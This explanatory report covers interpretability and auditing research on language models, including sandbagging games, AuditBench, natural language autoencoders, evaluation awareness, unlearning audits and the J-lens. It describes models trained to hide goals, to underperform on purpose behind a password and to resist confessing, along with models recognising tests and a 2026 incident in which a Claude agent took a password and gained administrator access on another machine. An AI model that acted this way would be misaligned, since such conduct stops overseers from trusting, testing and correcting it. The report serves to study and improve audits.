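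Two explanations may also fit the same evidence equally well. Nanda's example is a well-known experiment in which David Bau's research group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. The edit could have replaced the old fact, or it could have added the new fact so strongly that it overrode the old one. Later tests favoured the second explanation. When a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model's answer was Rome. The distinction matters for safety because knowledge that an edit only overrides may come back.

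A further test distinguished between the explanations in that case, but there may be no such test in others. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) cite recent work by Méloux and colleagues and by Sutter and colleagues, who question whether a model's behaviour has a single correct mechanistic explanation. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability.

An SAE can merge two concepts into one latent if they always appear together in its training text. Suppose activations have two numbers, the model represents fiction along (1, 0) and falsehood along (0, 1), and the training text always contains both in the same proportion, as in the activation (3, 4). An SAE could rebuild this activation with two latents, as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). It could also use one latent along (0.6, 0.8) with the value 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both rebuild the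 activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the single latent because 5 is less than 3 + 4. A researcher might label this latent "deception" and find that it detects every lie in the data. On new text, it would also be active for fiction that involves no deception.

The remedy is data that includes falsehoods that aren't fiction and fiction that nobody could mistake for a lie. More generally, an auditor should ask which rival explanations the developer considered and what test would have ruled them out. Sengupta and colleagues, who want to build interpretability into audits and certification, warn that persuasive but wrong explanations could give auditors false confidence in a model's safety.

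### Claiming that a model is not deceptive

The most valuable claim for a regulator would be that a model has no tendency to deceive. An inactive deception feature can't establish this, because the model may have another way to deceive that the feature dictionary doesn't capture.

Korznikov and colleagues found some evidence of how much a dictionary can miss. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, and set the SAEs to the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as features do in real text. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which most researchers would consider respectable. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43 per cent.

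Real features may be easier or harder to find than these random ones, so the percentages don't carry over directly to language models. But the SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones, and that bias is likely to occur in practice too, because training minimises the average error and a rare feature contributes very little to it. A feature that is active only when a model plans a serious deception is probably very rare.

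A recurring behaviour may not correspond to a single internal feature. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to reveal an attack by another. The program need not represent this tactic anywhere, because each move can come from a separate search through possible continuations. They don't think language models work quite like this, but they use the example to show that a behaviour can recur without a shared internal cause. A detector that looks for such a cause would then fail.

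Behavioural tests can't prove absence either, but at least one can calculate how much they leave open. The reasoning is the same as for an edit that backfires on 1 prompt in 100, which a test with 300 prompts has a 5 per cent chance of missing. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate p that fits a clean record of 300 independent trials is the one that solves:

`(1 − p)^300 = 0.05`

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01`

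A failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

If the auditor relies on a detector to notice failures, they must divide the upper limit on the failure rate by the detector's sensitivity. If the detector flags nothing in 300 trials, the limit is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent sensitivity, but about 10 per cent at 10 per cent sensitivity. Nobody knows the sensitivity for strategic deception, because labelled examples are lacking. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is false if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better.

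### Nanda's argument about reliability

Some researchers have hoped that interpretability would overcome these limits. They argue that a clever enough model could say whatever its testers want to hear, but that faking its own activations would be much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he used to believe this but no longer does. He wrote the essay in May 2025, partly in response to *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

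Nanda's main objection is that the argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural testing. Current interpretability tools produce errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Researchers can find deception with them, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before drawing a conclusion. He doesn't expect current research to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems by any method, where "highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

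Readers raised an objection in the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. They could then test how well the understood part works alone, instead of having to prove that the whole model contains no deception. Another participant replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model they address. A reconstruction might also carry over things nobody has understood, for instance in the exact values of its latents. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet could leave out up to a third of the variance, so the proposal would require much better tools than today's.

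Nanda's argument is convincing about proofs of absence, and the results of Korznikov and colleagues have since strengthened it. It is weaker against positive findings. A researcher who finds a feature, shows with good controls that it makes a model lie, and then uses it to predict new lies has learned something important without understanding the rest of the model. The argument is also partly a forecast, and Nanda says he isn't very confident about it. He says that large numbers of AI systems doing research could change the situation in ways he can't predict.

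### Interpretability as one layer among several

Nanda wants to keep interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. The others include reading a model's chain of thought, asking many copies the same question and looking for inconsistencies, and creating situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. Probes take little compute, so they could check every conversation. In one of his team's experiments, probes detected harmful requests about 99.9 per cent of the time, including requests disguised by new jailbreaks. He told 80,000 Hours that this sounds more impressive than it is, because the probes detected the user's intent rather than the model's, and few people had yet tried to fool them.

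The case for using several layers depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose a second, equally good detector rechecks each alarm from the detector with 95 per cent sensitivity and 1 per cent false alarms. If their errors are independent, the second detector confirms about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and 10 of the 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 9 to 90 per cent, but the share of deceptive answers the system misses also rises, from 5 to 10 per cent.

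The developer could instead run both detectors on every answer and respond if either raises an alarm. The system would then miss only 1 in 400 deceptive answers, but false alarms would roughly double, and fewer than 5 per cent of alarms would be correct. If the two detectors always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing in either arrangement.

A probe and a chain-of-thought monitor may share some mistakes. Researchers often label an answer as deceptive because the model wrote down its plan to deceive. As Smith and colleagues point out, a probe trained on such labels may learn to detect the written plan. It would then miss deception by a model that doesn't write down its plan, and so would the chain-of-thought monitor. This danger is limited for current models, which rarely manage complicated deception without reasoning in writing. A developer who wants credit for two layers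 of monitoring should report how many known cases of deception each one missed and how many both missed.

Checking a finding requires cases where somebody knows the right answer, such as scored audits of models with deliberately planted flaws. Nanda's team has moved towards work it can check this way. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes the team's shift from trying to understand models completely to choosing measurable tasks on today's models that bear on a specific safety goal.

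## Can an auditor who sees inside a model find what testing misses?

Nobody knows what an audit of an ordinary model should have found. To create audits they can score, researchers train a model to have a particular flaw, then ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to look for it. They call the flawed model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

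These experiments also bear on a dispute about how much access auditors need. In black-box testing, an auditor judges a model only by its inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect its weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. Its subjects include adversarial attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning, and an auditor can do more of all three with access to the weights.

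*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It gives three advantages of this access: the results show how the system would behave in practice, the same method works on any model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access, and studying model organisms is one way to find out.

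### A model with a hidden aim

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of the four found its hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to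 conceal that it did so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this model, which includes the three-out-of-four result, depended on access to the training data. Anyone who searches that data for "reward model" finds the Oxford documents almost immediately. When researchers later gave the task to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained on text that left out the documents. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way of searching the data. An outside auditor with the weights but not the data would lack this help.

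### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it conceals what it can do. If it does this on tests for dangerous abilities, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them did worse than they could on some tests unless the input contained a "password". The password let the red team prove the ability was still there. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on the activations. In a second phase, with 80 more hours, it could also fine-tune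 the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

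The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Three of the five were harmless, so the team would have done better in both phases by calling them all harmless.

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, including the probabilities it gives each token. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar answered 8. With the password, it gave the right answer, 11. Llama 3.1 8B also got this question wrong, so Cedar's mistake looked like a real lack of ability. After phase one, the blue team recommended Cedar as the only model fit for use.

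The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had expected from earlier experience. The blue team had no good way to check or calibrate the probes, so it gave them little weight. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team's predictions would have been somewhat better if it had relied on them.

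Fine-tuning helped most. Training on one correct answer from the same test brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. The blue team caught Cedar this way, and would probably have caught Oak if it had had time to try the method on hacking tasks. Harmless models sometimes improved as well, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it was there.

One game with one blue team can't give reliable success rates. The rules also protected the white-box methods by barring the red team from training its models directly against probes. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training can defeat probes, so a developer who wanted to fool an auditor might do better than this red team.

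### AuditBench

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat one once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming problems.

Each flaw has four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the flaw. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One used only examples of good concealment, while the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions.

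The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the flaw and succeeded if any was right. This is more lenient than a real audit, where nine false accusations would damage an auditor's credibility even if the tenth was true.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
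| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All of these except the honesty steering are black-box tools. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without it, the agent used the tools too rarely or with too little imagination to benefit.

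Having a model write the user's side of the conversation exposed one flaw that every white-box tool missed. The flaw was that some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. When asked to write a user's message, these models wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the flaw in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

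The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They helped the agent only on some models. On models with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised its average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when the flaw came from documents, but left it at about 34 per cent when the flaw came from conversations. On models trained with KTO, they lowered its success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The researchers had developed all the tools on 12 of the models without KTO, which may explain part of the difference.

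SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they did help with models biased against AI regulation. Using ordinary chat, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs on the easiest version. With SAEs, it saw latents related to AI governance, asked about the subject, and found the bias in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

In other cases the agent had the evidence but didn't use it. For example, when a model hard-coded the results of programming tests, the SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering misled the agent, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time on these.

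Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools. But an auditor still has to turn a clue into the right hypothesis, and a list of active latents helps little with that step.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues try to make the clues easier to read. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser (AV) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

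`loss = average of ||h − AR(AV(h))||²`

If the rebuilt activation is close to the original h, the text must carry much of the information that was in h.

The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt. At first it produces nonsense, because it has never had such a vector as input. The researchers therefore began by giving Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets and asking it to summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from each snippet's last activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the NLA explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.

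The second stage uses reinforcement learning to give the verbaliser a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately from the verbaliser's text. The reconstructor trains on the same texts at the same time. This stage raised the variance explained to between 60 and 80 per cent for three Claude models.

Nothing in this procedure rewards a description for being true. The two parts could even develop a private code that looks like English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

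Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also devised five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. The descriptions improved on all five during training, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. As they point out, a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the scores are weak evidence on whether an NLA finds anything that a reader of the transcript would miss.

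In a more informative experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector, so the description had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

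The main failure of NLA descriptions is confabulation. They often make false claims about the text, and more training didn't reduce the rate. For example, a description generated from a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, which they could compare with the text itself. Nobody knows whether these patterns also hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

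The verbaliser is a language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A probe is too simple to do this. The verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

### Unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. One concern was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make test results misleading. Anyone can see the model's suspicion if it writes it down, so the NLAs were meant to find cases where it doesn't.

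Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine a transcript from a blackmail test like the one Goel and colleagues used. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and said nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a constructed scenario.

To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never voiced any suspicion.

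The 5 per cent line comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate of flags could be from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so results just above 5 per cent mean little. Small errors also add up, because the method flags a transcript if the description of any one of 50 tokens is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts.

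Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved as it should in three comparisons.

- They compared evaluations with real use, where the measure was lower.
- They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose with steering towards it and fell with steering away from it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

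The steering result is the least persuasive of these, because steering adds a "testing" vector to the same activations that the verbaliser describes. The rewriting result is more persuasive because the researchers changed only the text, but it has another possible explanation. Some descriptions counted as showing awareness of testing because they described a task as matching the format of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. A model can recognise the style of a test question without concluding that it is being tested, and rewriting the question removes that style too.

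The evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 often represents something about evaluations without mentioning it, but doesn't establish the number of cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the place where the model voiced its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is suitable for comparing evaluations, but not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is in one.

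### An NLA in a scored audit

The same researchers returned to the model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, where the root cause of the behaviour is already known. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools and asked it to find that cause.

The agent could succeed with an NLA and no training data. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found this described in the NLA's output as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's training text contained none of the Oxford documents, so the knowledge probably came from the audited model, whose weights the NLA started from. SAEs didn't reliably help in any combination. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

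An auditor could not count on the same success elsewhere. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle layer because earlier work had found the relevant feature there. An NLA placed two thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models. The NLA also didn't help much to find more habits, and when the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it did well without the NLA.

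The computation required also limits use. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 powerful graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in even a single transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Knowledge that a developer says it has removed

Developers sometimes try to make a finished model forget dangerous material, which is called unlearning. If the model can then no longer answer test questions about the material, they may report that the knowledge is gone, but claims that something is absent are the hardest to prove.

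Shone and Dunlap also examined 23 public models that had undergone unlearning, in the same study that steered models with ordinary neurons. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes the results. The models' scores had fallen towards chance on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

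That comparison requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations. Examining the neurons helped explain how the knowledge had been hidden. In the models that looked best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity, which added noise and disrupted the answer. With other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end.

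In some models, restoring a small group of the altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports that changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough for a partial recovery. A low score on the standard test is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge has been removed. The study did not test whether any of these models could help an attacker, and it doesn't prove that complete removal is impossible.

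Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven studies to support its claim that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Anthropic found this too when it compared an unlearning method with GRAM, a method that directs each dangerous subject to its own module during training. Light fine-tuning easily restored what the unlearning method had suppressed. Deleting a GRAM module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. The largest model in that experiment had 5 billion parameters.

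*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) audits unlearned models by asking questions that point to a person without giving the name, then looking for the name in the model's intermediate layers. The logit lens may fail here because unlearning can change how those layers encode information. The audit instead uses a matrix that estimates how a small change in an early layer affects a later one, averaged over many texts.

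*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods and found none that both did well on the usual measures and gave users verifiable evidence of deletion. It proposes further training to create a clear difference between deleted and retained data, which an auditor with internal access can measure. But because the developer trains this difference into the model, it may show only that somebody ran the procedure.

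### What kind of access helped

These results support Casper and colleagues if "black-box" means an ordinary chat window. Chat alone found the flaw in about a third of AuditBench runs, and transcripts and prompting did very poorly at detecting sandbagging. But the improvement over these methods seldom came from reading activations. Fine-tuning was the most effective way to expose sandbagging, training data helped to reveal the hidden aim, and output probabilities showed that models had kept their knowledge of cyberattacks.

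Even AuditBench's best "black-box" tools need control over the raw text that enters the model, which a chat window doesn't offer. An auditor negotiating for access might therefore do better to ask for these kinds of access before activations. The hidden-aim audit is the best counterexample, because an NLA found the cause there without any training data. A developer could also offer fine-tuning and raw-text prompting as a service while keeping the weights to itself, which would reduce the risk of theft.

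### How natural are planted flaws?

The auditors' success rates would carry over to real models only if planted flaws resembled accidental ones. Planted flaws may well be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerged gradually throughout training might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues say that a password-locked model may recover its abilities more easily than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to.

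Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team trained sandbagging directly into its models, so they never had to reason about it in writing, whereas a current model probably would. AuditBench planted the same 14 flaws using different types of training, and average success across tools ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest type to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Nobody knows which type produces flaws closer to natural ones, or whether either comes close.

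For a few naturally occurring flaws, auditors later find the cause and can check their explanation against it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Korean or another language to a prompt written in English. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very little evidence that the user was a foreign speaker. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

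In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate method showed that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and used that answer. In both cases, though, the auditors already had a transcript in which something had visibly gone wrong. An auditor looking for a well-hidden flaw would first have to find such a transcript.

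## What have developers learned from the internals of their own models?

A developer can search its model's transcripts, training data and activations together, which few outside auditors can do. It also decides what to publish. Only Anthropic can edit Claude's activations, and only OpenAI can edit those of its closed models, so readers have to trust the results of such experiments unless the company lets outsiders repeat them.

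### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations in 2025, according to Nanda. But it was far better than earlier models at recognising that it was being tested, so it might have behaved differently with real users.

Anthropic's researchers used a contrast vector to try to stop Sonnet from recognizing evaluations as tests. They computed the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted that difference while running the evaluations. This seems to have worked, so the researchers could use the evaluations again.

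If a model misbehaves more after such an edit, it probably behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But the two kinds of prompt also differ in other ways. A model that no longer finds a scenario artificial may also stop finding it suspicious. It may then do things it would have refused to do for a real user who asked in a suspicious way. Comparing the edit with random directions of the same size would not rule out this loss of suspicion.

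The experiment is self-reported. Nanda, who works for a competitor, thinks highly of it, but his praise isn't a replication. He is most struck by how simple the successful method was, since it required only a subtraction and no reverse-engineering of the model.

### OpenAI's persona features

In early 2025, researchers discovered that narrow training can have broad effects. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

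OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o later that year. They ran an SAE on the model before and after fine-tuning to find latents that had become more active. Several seemed to represent personas, and a "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect on misalignment. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

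This suggests why the training had such broad effects. A model trained on fiction and online arguments already represents the kind of person who gives bad advice on purpose. Strengthening that representation may fit the new examples more easily than learning to write insecure code as a separate behavior, and the character then also appears in conversations about other topics.

The edits worked in both directions, which is better evidence than a label or a correlation. Other latents mattered too, so the persona may not account for all of the misalignment. Outside groups have checked the behaviour itself by producing emergent misalignment in open models, but the findings about GPT-4o's latents are OpenAI's own.

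### What the J-lens reads

An SAE's latents need labels, and these are often wrong. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, whose output is already in words. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

The logit lens does something similar, but it usually gives nonsense in early layers because it relies on a concept having the same direction in every layer. The J-lens first converts the activation into the form it would have in the final layer.

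To get the translation, the researchers measure how a tiny change in each number of an activation would change each number in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian matrix. They average these tables over many token positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. With W_U for the matrix that produces token scores, the lens calculates:

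`word scores = W_U × norm(J h)`

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose activations had two numbers, and in the final layer the first stood for "spider" and the second for "web". The logit lens would read an activation of (3, 1) from an earlier layer as mostly "spider". But if the later layers on average swap the numbers and double the one that started second, J turns (3, 1) into (2, 3). Without the rescaling, "web" gets the higher score.

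Averaging over many prompts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. If a user asks the model to reply "yes" when a riddle describes a spider, the representation of a spider makes "yes" more likely in that conversation. Across 1,000 other prompts, it would mostly make the model more likely to write "spider".

In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens listed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". Other readouts showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, identified what a protein does from its sequence, and recognised search results as an attempt to manipulate it.

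Each token has its own J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the model's activations, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. The paper therefore defines the J-space as the activations that are combinations of a small number of these vectors with only positive weights. It calls the limit on that number somewhat arbitrary and tries several values.

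### Does the model use these words?

The paper's central claim is that the J-space works like a "global workspace", a term from a theory of the human brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run separately, and a small shared store makes some of their results available to all the others. Establishing this for a language model requires evidence that the words in the J-space influence what the model does, not just that they are plausible.

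One of the edits swaps two words. The researchers measure how strongly an activation points along each word's J-lens vector, swap the two values, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (5, 1, 2) would become (1, 5, 2). If the model then reasons as though the second word had been there from the start, the model was using that part of the activation.

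The researchers also suppressed the whole J-space. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. This pattern is more informative than a general drop in performance would have been, because indiscriminate damage would probably have harmed fluency too.

A training experiment provides further support. The researchers trained a model to explain relevant ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they never trained it on how to behave in those. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This suggests that training a model on what it would say if interrupted can change how it reasons silently.

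These findings concern reasoning and reporting, and the paper takes no position on whether the model experiences anything. It also lists differences between the model and the brain. For example, the theory describes signals that loop back through the brain's processors, whereas a standard transformer passes each activation through its layers once.

### What the J-lens found in audits

In its alignment evaluations, Anthropic found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in the J-space when the model's output showed no sign of them. It sometimes also found "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. Removing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour, much like Anthropic's edit to Sonnet 4.5.

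The method also worked on two models with known flaws. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These readouts are more convincing than those from ordinary models because the researchers could compare the words with how each model had been trained.

A lens that lists the top 10 words for each token at each of 60 layers produces 600,000 words from a 1,000-token transcript. Some will look sinister by chance, and a word like "trick" could come from a passage about card games. An auditor would need to choose the suspicious words in advance and count how often they appear in harmless transcripts.

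The lens has vectors only for single tokens, although the paper describes extensions for phrases, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. It also measures the effect of very small changes, so it may not predict what a large edit does. It gives less detail than the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, but it leaves less room for fabrication because it is a fixed calculation rather than a second language model.

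In October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that some token positions contribute very noisy values to the original lens's average, which weights all positions equally. A revised version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. It was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

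Outsiders can test the method on open models. Neuronpedia offers readouts for these models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of them. Anthropic also invited experts to comment and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory for the brain. None of this independently confirms what Anthropic found inside Claude.

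### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic soon had to explain behaviour that nobody had planted. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed some transcripts from models that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Both searches were of text, which shows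 that investigators have to find the right transcript before examining activations is of any use.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its task impossible by giving the target machine a duplicate network address. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but had no way to do so. It then found someone else's machine, took a password from a file, and gained administrator access.

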